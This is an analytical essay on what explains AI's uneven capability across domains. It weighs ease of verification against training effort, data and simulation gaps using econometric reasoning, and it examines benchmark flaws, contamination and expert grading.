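Without essay writing, the two columns of ratings are identical, so there is no unique answer. Verification ease could be worth 16 points and data abundance 0, or the reverse, or 8 each, or even 30 and −14. All of these combinations fit the five remaining scores perfectly, and adding a thousand more domains with equal ratings wouldn't help choose between them. Some statistics programs drop one of the columns and assign all 16 points to the other.

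Separating each additional factor takes another unusual domain, one that breaks the pattern in a different way. If all four of Karpathy's factors rose and fell together across the ordinary domains, the analyst would need at least three unusual ones to separate them. With exactly three, the model would again fit their scores perfectly, and she would have nothing left to check it against.

### Real domains that break the pattern

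One of the clearest real cases is computer use, which means operating ordinary software through its screen, as a person does, to order a product or file a tax return. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that such tasks are easy to check, because you can see whether the product appears in the order list. But progress has been much slower than in programming and mathematics.

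Patel argues that a domain also has to be "grindable", meaning that a model can make many attempts in parallel, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can restart from the same point. For a programming task, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of one code repository. Amazon, however, would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout on its site. Developers can build imitations of Gmail or Slack, but Patel says this still takes a lot of labour.

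He also concedes other causes, namely that models see far less good visual data than text in pretraining, and that video fills the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once, much faster than text does. Computer use therefore differs from programming in at least three ways, and one case is not enough to tell which difference matters.

Computer use may not be an exception to the verification account. Wei's five properties concern the check itself, and by that definition computer use is highly verifiable. Karpathy's definition, which Willison quotes, also requires that a model can start again and make many attempts. Under this requirement, verifiability already includes grindability, and slow progress in computer use is expected.

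Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, proposes a related factor, the gap between simulation and reality. Robots can learn to walk in a simulator because the floor doesn't move. Hammering a nail is harder to learn that way because the simulator has to reproduce the forces and friction between the hand and the hammer. If it is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that fails with a real hammer.

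Lee thinks programming and mathematics resemble walking. A programming language has exact rules, so skills learned in a training environment carry over to real programs, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that can be written in Lean. Almost every white-collar profession involves dealing with other people, whom nobody can simulate well. He therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

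Programming is high on both Patel's factor and Lee's, and winning court cases is low on both. Training AI for sales calls could separate the two factors. If an AI model plays the customer, a developer can run thousands of calls at once and restart any of them, so the task is grindable. But the gap between simulation and reality is still large if the simulated customer buys for reasons that would not persuade a real one. Skills that worked on real customers would favour Patel's factor, and skills that failed with them would favour Lee's.

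Essay writing poses the opposite difficulty, because models wrote good essays early even though essays can't be tested quickly and reliably. Robin Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, attributes this to the huge databases of human writing from which developers first built language models. He finds it plausible that verification explains the faster gains in mathematics and coding. Causes may well differ between domains, but if an analyst can choose a separate explanation for each domain, no result can count against those explanations.

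Someone who prefers the verification account could also argue that essays are easier to check than they look. Developers pay people to compare chatbot answers, and Karpathy suggests that a council of AI judges could score writing reasonably well. He also says that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. If so, an analyst can always raise a domain's verification rating after learning that AI is good at it.

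A computer can test a program in a little-used programming language about as quickly as one in Python, so comparing the two largely rules out testing speed as an explanation for uneven capability. But the little-used language has far less public code to learn from. It also has few users and so few paying customers, which gives AI developers little reason to build training environments for it. If a model does worse in that language, either the shortage of data or the shortage of training environments could be the cause.

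Even an exception such as Lean is hard to interpret. There is much less public Lean code than Python code, yet Lee describes the use of Lean as a key step in AI's recent progress in mathematics. Lean programs are extremely easy to check, which supports the verification account, but AI companies have also put a lot of work into mathematical proof, which supports the training effort account. The case suggests that developers can overcome a shortage of public code, but it does not show how they did so.

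Games and puzzles that no developer has targeted ought to help separate these explanations, because they are easy to check and have almost no market. Chess was once such a case. Karpathy recalls that chess play improved a lot between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that some people took this for general progress. He attributes it to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI put into pretraining. Chess had always been easy to check, so if he is right, ease of checking was not enough. But adding the data increased training effort and data abundance at the same time, so we can't separate their effects in this case.

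AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. Lee cites it as a case where practice in a near-perfect simulation was enough for superhuman play. The game and the ease of checking were the same for AlphaZero as for GPT-4, but their developers trained them differently.

### More factors than cases

The list of possible causes has grown with each awkward case. Karpathy's formula has four factors. Grindability, the gap between simulation and reality, the size of the context window, and how finely feedback scores partial progress bring the total to eight. The four awkward cases here are computer use, essay writing, little-used languages and games.

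A model with as many coefficients as domains can fit any set of scores exactly. Even a smaller model can fit well by chance. If an analyst fits k factors made of random numbers to the scores of n domains, the factors will explain on average k/(n − 1) of the variation. Four random factors would explain 80% of the variation across six domains on average, so a finding that Karpathy's four factors explain 80% would be no better than chance.

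Adding a factor after an awkward result is reasonable if the new factor leads to a prediction that could fail. Patel adds grindability, and he predicts that computer use will improve quickly once AI models can themselves build accurate copies of common applications. If progress stays slow after such copies become cheap and plentiful, a lack of grindability was not the main obstacle. Fast progress would be less conclusive, because spending on computer use would probably rise at the same time.

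### What economists learned from growth regressions

Economists have had the same difficulty explaining why some countries grow faster than others. They usually regress a country's growth rate on possible causes such as schooling, investment and political stability. In *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, Sala-i-Martin (1997) selected 63 variables from this literature. He complained that theory gives little guidance on which variables belong in the equation, and that a variable can be significant alongside two others but not when a fourth is added.

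Sala-i-Martin responded by trying a very large number of combinations. He kept three standard variables in every regression: income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment in 1960. He then tested each of 59 others alongside every trio of the remaining 58. This took 30,856 regressions per variable, or about 1.8 million in all, and he ran the whole set again with the investment rate included.

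The economists Ross Levine and David Renelt had earlier used a strict test for such results. It rejects a variable if even one regression reverses the sign of its effect or makes it insignificant. In Sala-i-Martin's data, only one of the 59 variables passed, the share of the population that follows Confucianism. That share is zero in most countries and mainly picks out the fast-growing economies of East Asia. A factor such as "the work happens entirely on a computer" might similarly do well across AI domains because it picks out domains already known to be strong.

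Sala-i-Martin thought the test was too strict, partly because many of the variables measured similar things. He took a weighted average over all the regressions, giving more weight to those that fitted better, and accepted a variable if at least 95% of the resulting distribution lay on one side of zero. In the same regressions, 21 of the 59 variables passed this rule and only one passed the earlier test.

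Later work did not settle on a single equation. *Determinants of Long-Term Growth* (Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller, 2004) averaged across models and found 18 of 67 variables to be robust. *We Just Averaged over Two Trillion Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (Steel and Ley, 1999) also found that some variables matter, but that the probability of being the right model was spread over many models. Averaging represents the uncertainty better than any one regression, but a variable that stays robust has been shown only to correlate stably with growth, not to cause it.

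In *Growth Econometrics*, Durlauf, Johnson and Temple (2004) count about as many proposed causes of growth as there are countries with data. They suggest that the main obstacle to identifying the causes may be "the small number of countries in the world". Their sample has 102 countries, far more than the handful of domains for which AI researchers have comparable scores.

The historical record has almost no cases for some comparisons. Durlauf and his co-authors give the example of democracy's effect on growth in poor countries, which is hard to estimate because few of them were stable multi-party democracies in the twentieth century. AI researchers have the same trouble because there are few domains that are easy to check but that developers have neglected.

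The regressions also assume that each cause works the same way everywhere. *Growth Economics and Reality* (Brock and Durlauf, 2000) argues that much of the growth literature rests on implausible assumptions about the variables, the errors and the coefficients. One of its tests is exchangeability, which Durlauf and colleagues explain as meaning that nothing a researcher knows about a country helps her guess the regression's error for that country. AI domains would probably fail this test, because an analyst who knows that AI companies employ thousands of programmers and few lawyers has reason to expect programming to do better than the regression predicts.

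Hanson's two explanations raise the same issue, since they imply that verification matters most in mathematics and data matters most in essay writing. An economist could let the coefficients vary between groups of countries, but Durlauf and his co-authors note that such methods need large samples. Six domains are too few to estimate separate coefficients for each one.

### Dividing the credit by convention

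Some statistical methods, such as ridge regression, give a definite answer even when the factors overlap completely. Ridge regression picks the coefficients that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. In the five domains of the invented table where the ratings match, every pair of effects that adds up to 16 fits equally well, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the two effects are equal, so with a small λ the answer is about 8 and 8.

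That answer depends on the units. If the analyst had doubled every verification rating, using a scale of 2 to 10 instead of 1 to 5, the same domains and scores would lead ridge regression to give verification ease 12.8 points and data abundance 3.2, measured on the original scale. Analysts usually avoid this by putting every factor on a common scale first. In this example, the even split results from that choice of scale, and the scores provide no evidence for it. Ridge regression is still useful for predicting scores in domains where the two factors rise and fall together as before, because those predictions depend only on the total of 16.

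Shapley shares come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a team's winnings by giving each member the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. In a regression, the factors are the members and the winnings are the share of variation that the model explains. When two factors match exactly, whichever joins first adds everything the pair can explain and the other adds nothing, so each gets half.

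If the analyst adds economic value to the model, with the same ratings as the other two factors, the share for verification ease falls from 50% to 33%, although she has learned nothing new about checking. If she instead splits verification ease into the speed and the cost of a check, and both have the same ratings as before, the two together get 67%, so she can raise the credit for a favoured explanation by listing it under more names.

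The Shapley shares are exactly one half each whether or not the table includes essay writing, even though the scores favor an even split only when it is included. Without it, the scores support every split equally.

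## Scores that depend on how easily answers can be checked

The methods in the last section all take the capability scores as given, but the scores also depend on how easily answers can be checked, whether or not capability does.

Analysts must infer an AI model's capability from its scores, which depend on both what the model can do and who or what grades it. Work that is hard to check may have no benchmark and so be left out of the comparison, or its scores may be noisy because they rest on a few human judgements. Where checking is easy, an automatic check may pass work that an expert would reject. Easy-to-check domains could therefore score higher than others even if AI were equally good at everything.

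### Which tasks get a benchmark

Wei's remark that hard-to-check benchmarks struggle to become popular also applies to tasks within a domain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely shared chart of "time horizons", which tracks how long a software task AI models can complete. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that it can score all the tasks automatically, and that this tends to make them less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring tilts benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks even within computer science.

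This selection narrows the range of the data. To estimate the effect of easy checking, an analyst needs some domains where answers are easy to check and some where they are hard to check. If ease of checking varies only a third as much among domains with benchmarks as among domains in general, she needs about nine times as many domains for the same precision.

The selection of domains can also bias the estimate, and not always in favour of the verification account. Suppose half of all domains are easy to check, and half of the easy domains and half of the hard ones have large markets. A domain's capability score is 50, plus 20 if it is easy to check and 20 if its market is large. The easy domains then average 80 and the hard ones 60, a gap of 20. If nobody builds benchmarks for domains that are hard to check and have small markets, the remaining hard domains all have large markets and average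 70. The gap shrinks to 10, half the true effect.

Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises when two factors both influence whether a case enters the sample, which here depends on whether a benchmark exists. The analyst can recover the full 20 points by comparing only domains with large markets, but she has to know that market size affected which domains have benchmarks.

### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers reject

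METR (2026) measured how much automatic checks overstate success in programming. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model proposes a code change, which passes or fails a set of tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 problems in three projects.

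The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Acceptance was about 35 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and about 24 points below it afterwards (standard error 2.7), so nearly a third of the raw gap reflected how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. The maintainers would not have adopted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, and others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

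METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't have done better work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers also worked without the automated tools they normally use. An earlier METR comparison used 18 much harder tasks, one model and METR's own staff as reviewers, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

A simple formula shows how such errors distort comparisons between domains. Let p be the share of tasks that a model really solves, s the chance that the grader passes a good answer and f the chance that it passes a bad one. The expected score is

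sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks in both programming and consulting. The programming tests pass 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, so the score is 62%. The consulting graders are strict, passing 70% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, so the score is 31%. Programming looks twice as strong, although the model is equally good at both. (All of these numbers are invented.)

If the analyst knows s and f, she can solve for p. She can estimate s and f by asking experts to check a sample of answers that passed and a sample that failed. The errors probably differ even among domains where answers are easy to check. A valid Lean proof is wrong only if it proves the wrong statement, so scores in formal mathematics are likely to need less correction than scores in programming.

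### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after experts had screened 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and the reviews found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems. One set of tests, for example, required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.

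OpenAI's audit found 82 flawed problems, which is 16.4% of the whole set even if the 362 problems it didn't cover have no flaws. Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score 83.6%, and the best reported score at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

In a later audit of coding benchmarks, OpenAI explained that programmers write the tests in a code change to validate that particular change. The tests therefore don't define a general standard for solving the problem. In METR's own sample, only one of 27 problems had a valid fix that failed the tests. But OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up.

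OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen benchmark problems and their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend 15 turns on each problem trying to draw out what GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. This shows that the models had memorised some of the benchmark, but not how many points that added to their scores.

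Remembering a project helps most when the tests check for something the problem doesn't explicitly request. In one task, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter in a later version. A skilled programmer who had never seen the project would probably have failed.

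Contamination is probably worse in domains where answers are easy to check. Public bug fixes and competition problems are easy to turn into benchmarks because they come with tests or answers, but those answers are also on the internet, where developers collect training data. New tasks that experts write for human grading expose fewer answers. Part of programming's lead over consulting could therefore come from memorized solutions.

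### Expert judgement

Human graders can score hard-to-check work, but they are slow and expensive. In 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, which tests AI on realistic tasks from industries such as finance, law and retail. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, the people who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years of experience, and each task took a human expert four to seven hours. Other experts then compared human and AI work without knowing which was which, spending about an hour on each question. In the first results, human experts narrowly beat the 2025 models, which lost mostly because of poor formatting or failure to follow instructions exactly.

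An expert's approval is also an imperfect measure. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), researchers ran 30 AI-written performance fixes that maintainers had adopted. Nine gave no significant speed-up or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked.

Experts can also be biased against AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers about changes that had already passed automatic checks. For changes that only added tests, 79.5% said they were likely to accept a human's work without asking for further explanation, compared with 61.5% for an AI's. METR avoided this bias by hiding the source of each change.

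Open-ended research is one of the hardest kinds of work to grade. In 2026 a Princeton-led group tested AI agents on it using "shadow evaluations", described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The group asked the writers of two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The original writers reviewed the results and rejected both.

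Two rejections are very little data. If agents produced an acceptable paper half the time, two attempts would still both fail a quarter of the time. By comparison, a score of 80% on a 500-task benchmark has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A reader pointed out that the results depend on the software that organises the agent's work as well as on the model.

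The group read the agents' logs for more than a hundred hours, and what it found is more informative than the two verdicts. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. The AI tools they used to review their drafts produced many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Since they had a partly reliable check and failed to act on it, the lack of a checker doesn't fully explain their failure. A supporter of the verification account could reply that models had never practised acting on this kind of criticism, because nobody could reliably reward them for doing it well.

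### OpenAI's success rates by type of task

OpenAI has published data on real work that its staff hand to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company scores these tasks. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, leaving out those whose outcome it cannot clearly determine.

A November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gave success rates for several types of task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists August-to-October rates for broader categories, and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two more.

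| Type of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

The ranking of domains by success rate doesn't match how easily their answers can be checked. Inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users, ranks last even though an engineer can test it fairly easily by comparing its output and speed with the old version's. Communication tasks have no such test, but their success rate is almost three times as high.

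These figures appear to count against the verification account, but the scoring could produce this pattern. Suppose staff delegate 100 communication tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 18 clearly fail and 42 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 69%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 82%. The more uncertain cases a type of work has, the less informative its published rate is, and hard-to-check work probably has the most. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct, and a classifier would probably miss more of these in a written summary than in code that crashes.

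Delegation creates another problem. Staff choose which tasks to give to agents, and ease of checking probably influences that choice. Suppose a researcher saves three hours when an agent succeeds and spends some time checking the result whether it succeeds or not. Delegating is worth her while if

chance of success × 3 hours > checking time.

If checking takes three minutes, she should delegate any task with more than about a 2% chance of success. If it takes an hour and a half, she should delegate only those with more than a 50% chance. Suppose that in both kinds of work the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The tasks she delegates will succeed 51% of the time where checking is quick and 75% where it is slow. The agents are equally capable at both, but the hard-to-check work has a much higher success rate because she delegates only the tasks more likely to succeed.

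Between March and October, agents' success rate on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The company could remove this uncertainty by giving agents a random sample of all research tasks, including ones that nobody would normally delegate.

### Whether hard-to-check abilities follow the same curve

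In June 2026 Anthropic and the philosopher Toby Ord disagreed over whether hard-to-check abilities follow the same curve as easy-to-check ones. Current scores can't settle this, because a fixed lag and a widening gap can produce the same scores at any one moment.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives its doubling time as four months. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours for easy-to-check work and one hour for hard-to-check work. If both double every four months, hard-to-check work will reach 16 hours in 16 months and stay 16 months behind. If the horizon for hard-to-check work doubles every eight months instead, it will take 32 months to reach 16 hours, and by then the horizon for easy-to-check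 work will be 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

METR found weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers is widening. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to about 20 points a year. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

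Percentage points are also a poor unit for comparing domains. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI has no interval scale, on which every step represents the same amount of improvement. Going from 40% to 50% on one benchmark may be a larger or smaller advance than going from 80% to 90% on another. Task length in human hours is a better candidate because its unit is the same in every domain.

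Even task lengths measured in human working time need careful interpretation. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI complete real tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success, and agents at Google complete tasks of about nine minutes at the same rate. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. But METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. This difference alone could reduce the gap to three- or fourfold, and the remaining gap also depends on which tasks staff choose to delegate.

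In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America, summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That is clear progress, but two ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

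To settle the disagreement, researchers would need hard-to-check tasks ranging from an hour to several weeks, with completion times from people who had done them. Experts would grade human and AI work without knowing which was which, with old and new models' work in the same batch in case the experts' standards had changed over the years. They would grade easy-to-check tasks the same way, so that a difference in graders could not explain a difference in growth. The researchers would then compare the doubling times for the two kinds of task. If each grading took an hour, as in GDPval, 100 tasks, ten models and three graders would require 3,000 hours of expert time.

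## Training effort that developers do not report

Even if experts graded every domain equally well, an analyst comparing domains would still not know how much training effort developers had put into each one. If she compares capability with how easy the work in each domain is to check, she cannot separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of training effort.

### The bias from leaving effort out

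Suppose that capability C depends on verification ease V and training effort T:

C = α + βV + γT + ε.

Here β is the gain from one more unit of verification ease when effort stays the same, and γ is the gain from one more unit of effort when verification ease stays the same. The error ε covers everything else and is unrelated to V and T. Suppose also that developers put more effort into domains that are easier to check:

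T = τ + δV + u.

The slope δ is the amount by which effort rises per unit of verification ease, and u is the part of effort that has nothing to do with it. This equation describes a pattern and makes no claim about its cause. Substituting it into the first gives

C = (α + γτ) + (β + γδ)V + (γu + ε).

If an analyst has no figures for effort and fits a line predicting capability (C) from verification ease (V), the slope is β + γδ. Econometricians call the γδ term omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if effort has no effect on capability (γ = 0) or does not vary with verification ease (δ = 0). If both are positive, the slope overstates the effect of easy checking at a given level of effort.

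Suppose all three factors are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the verification effect is 0.2, the effort effect is 0.8 and δ is 0.9. The slope is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. The slope would also be 0.92 if effort had no effect and verification ease had an effect of 0.92.

The two worlds have the same slope, and in each of them verification ease accounts for about 85% of the variation in capability. The points also scatter around the line by the same amount. In the world where effort matters, most of that scatter comes from differences in effort that verification ease does not predict, while in the other world it comes from unknown causes. A chart of a thousand domains would look the same in both, so it could not identify whether effort matters.

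If someone made legal drafting one unit easier to check and developers put no more training effort into it, capability would rise by 0.2 in the world where effort matters and by 0.92 in the one where it doesn't. A firm that relied on the slope could expect more than four times the improvement it would get.

### Mediator or confounder

The figure of 0.92 isn't always wrong. It depends on why developers put more effort into easy-to-check domains.

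Developers may put more training effort into a domain because it is easy to check. In an interview at the Sequoia event, Karpathy said that verifiability makes a domain tractable because developers can "throw a huge amount of reinforcement learning at it" (*Andrej Karpathy*, 2026). Effort then mediates the effect of easy checking on capability. When a domain becomes one unit easier to check, developers add 0.9 units of effort, which raises capability by 0.72. Easier checking also raises capability by 0.2 directly. The total effect is 0.92, so a forecaster who uses the simple slope gets the correct answer.

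Market value may attract the training effort instead. In the same interview, Karpathy said that economically valuable work gets more training environments, and that developers probably skip many checkable tasks because the resulting skill would not be useful. Market value would then confound the comparison, because it also gives firms a reason to write tests. If someone built a checker for a domain with few paying customers, developers would not put more training effort into it, and capability would rise by only 0.2.

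Both could be true at once. If 0.5 of the 0.9 arises because easy checking attracts effort, and the other 0.4 because market value raises both ease of checking and effort, the total effect of easier checking is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

| | Easy checking attracts all the extra effort | Market value attracts all of it | Some of each (0.5 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope when the analyst leaves effort out | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
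| Total effect (developers can change their effort) | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Direct effect (effort stays fixed) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the analyst obtained figures for effort and added them to the regression, the coefficient on verification ease would be 0.2 in all three columns. That is the right figure for someone deciding whether a checker is worth building on a fixed budget. For someone forecasting how AI will do at legal work once a good checker exists, it is right only in the column where market value attracts all the effort, and too low in the other two. The forecaster would do better to control for market value and leave effort out, which gives the correct total effect in every column. This requires some domains where market value and verification ease do not go together.

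Controlling for effort can also give a wrong estimate of the direct effect. Suppose developers put more effort into a domain if it is easy to check or if its tasks suit a language model, perhaps because they are all text, and suppose these two traits are unrelated. Among domains with equal effort, the hard-to-check ones will then tend to suit language models better, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with checking. This is collider bias again, because both traits influence effort.

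Let effort be 0.9 times verification ease plus 0.6 times suitability, and let each unit of suitability also add 0.1 directly to capability. In a regression on verification ease and effort, the coefficient on verification ease is

0.2 − 0.1 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.05,

a quarter of the true direct effect. To correct this, the analyst would need to measure suitability as well.

### Public evidence on effort by domain

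In the discussion that Patel published, Beren Millidge of Zyphra described a future he considers unlikely, in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment but something still blocks it in the real world. If that picture were accurate, a list of every developer's training environments, with the number of tasks in each domain, would explain most of the unevenness in AI capability. Nobody outside the companies has such a list, and the public evidence is a poor substitute.

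Some information about this effort comes from the press. In September 2025 The Information reported that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* mentions in passing that labs spend billions of dollars on such environments. Both figures are totals, so they don't show whether programming received 30% of the money or 80%.

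News reports about hiring give more detail about particular domains. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. This shows that OpenAI put some effort into finance, but not how much, because the hourly pay leaves out the compute used to train on the bankers' work. Even 100 bankers working full time for a year would cost only about $30 million. Press coverage is also uneven, so a domain with no coverage may still have received a lot of money.

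Epoch AI's January 2026 FAQ on training environments draws on interviews with 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. They described enterprise workflows as a growing area alongside coding. Their accounts help show the direction of change, but an analyst can't use them to work out spending in each domain.

A developer usually publishes a system card or model card with a new model, describing its tests and risks. These cards report the model's scores in each domain, which an analyst already knows, but generally omit what the developer did to produce the scores.

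The most systematic record of these omissions is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. It was still the latest edition in October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers tightened others. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure in 2025.

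Three of the indicators directly concern effort by domain. One is whether a company discloses which domains its training data covers, and in what proportions. IBM met this indicator and the other four about the properties of training data. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, may also have met this one. Of the other 11 companies, eight met none of the five, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta met only the one about the data's size.

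Another indicator covers how a company divides its compute between teams. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek reported this, but a team may work on several domains, so the figures may not show how much compute each domain received.

The third is about which capabilities the developer deliberately worked on after pretraining. Seven companies answered. The others tended to list things their models do well without making clear whether they had trained for them. If an analyst used such a list to measure training effort, any explanation of capability based on it would be circular.

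Developers disclose least about training inputs, the information analysts most need. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of the 34 indicators on data, compute and other inputs. They assessed models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which are now well behind the frontier. They also note that companies disclose least about the models that probably used the most compute.

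Anthropic's standard explanation for not reporting its training effort is that the information is proprietary. Google argues that exact compute figures could help competitors and bad actors work out its methods, and that details of training data could help someone poison that data. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason not to disclose details of their training data.

Even IBM, which scored 95, breaks down its costs by stage of training rather than by subject. It put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, with $4 million for data processing, $2 million for hyperparameter searches (trial runs to choose training settings), $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Any of these stages could have favoured programming or legal text.

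The EU's AI Act may force developers to disclose a little more. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. The duty took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary. They reviewed five published summaries and passed four, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss open model Apertus. The summary for Microsoft's Phi model did not pass.

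Small teams can evidently meet the requirement, so the effort of writing a summary probably isn't what stops the large companies. But a summary covers the sources of data, so an analyst could not learn from it how much compute a developer used for practice in each domain, or how many staff worked on it.

Open models with published data mixes give the best figures. DeepSeek's R1 paper, as published in Nature in September 2025, reports that reinforcement learning used about 26,000 prompts in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and engineering, 15,000 in logic and 66,000 general ones. A learned reward model scored the general prompts because they had no answer key. Prompt counts are an imperfect measure of effort, because a model may attempt one prompt far more often than another, and a hard programming task takes more compute per attempt than a short question.

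| Evidence | What it reveals about effort in each domain | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports of total spending | Nothing about the split | Poor |
| Press reports of expert hiring | That some effort exists, in the domains that make the news | Fair for existence, poor for amount |
| Epoch AI's interviews | Which areas are growing | Fair for direction, poor for amount |
| System cards | Mostly scores, which are results of the effort | Very poor |
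| Companies' lists of capabilities they trained for | Yes or no for each capability, from seven of 13 companies | Fair for existence, poor for amount |
| EU training-data summaries | Sources of data, with none from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026 | Poor |
| Published data mixes of open models | Tokens or prompts in each domain | Good, but only for those models |

Combining these proxies would not remove most of the bias if effort closely follows verification ease. In the world where the true verification effect is 0.2 and effort has a correlation of 0.9 with verification ease, the regression without a proxy gives a coefficient of 0.92 on verification ease. Adding a proxy whose correlation with true effort is 0.89 lowers that coefficient to about 0.61, still three times the true effect. Such a proxy is probably far better than anything an analyst could build from the table.

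Verification ease predicts 81% of the variation in training effort. Only the other 19% can help separate their effects on capability, and the noise in the proxy for effort is larger than that. A fuller record of effort kept by developers would have to be very accurate to separate them.

### Chess and GPT-4

Karpathy attributed GPT-4's better chess to OpenAI adding chess games to the pretraining data, an example of what unreported effort could do. According to *Andrej Karpathy*, he said in the interview that "a huge amount of chess data" went in because someone at OpenAI decided to add it, and that this was public information he had seen on the internet. The AI-written summary that Karpathy posted is more cautious, and describes extra chess data as something that "may also have been" a cause.

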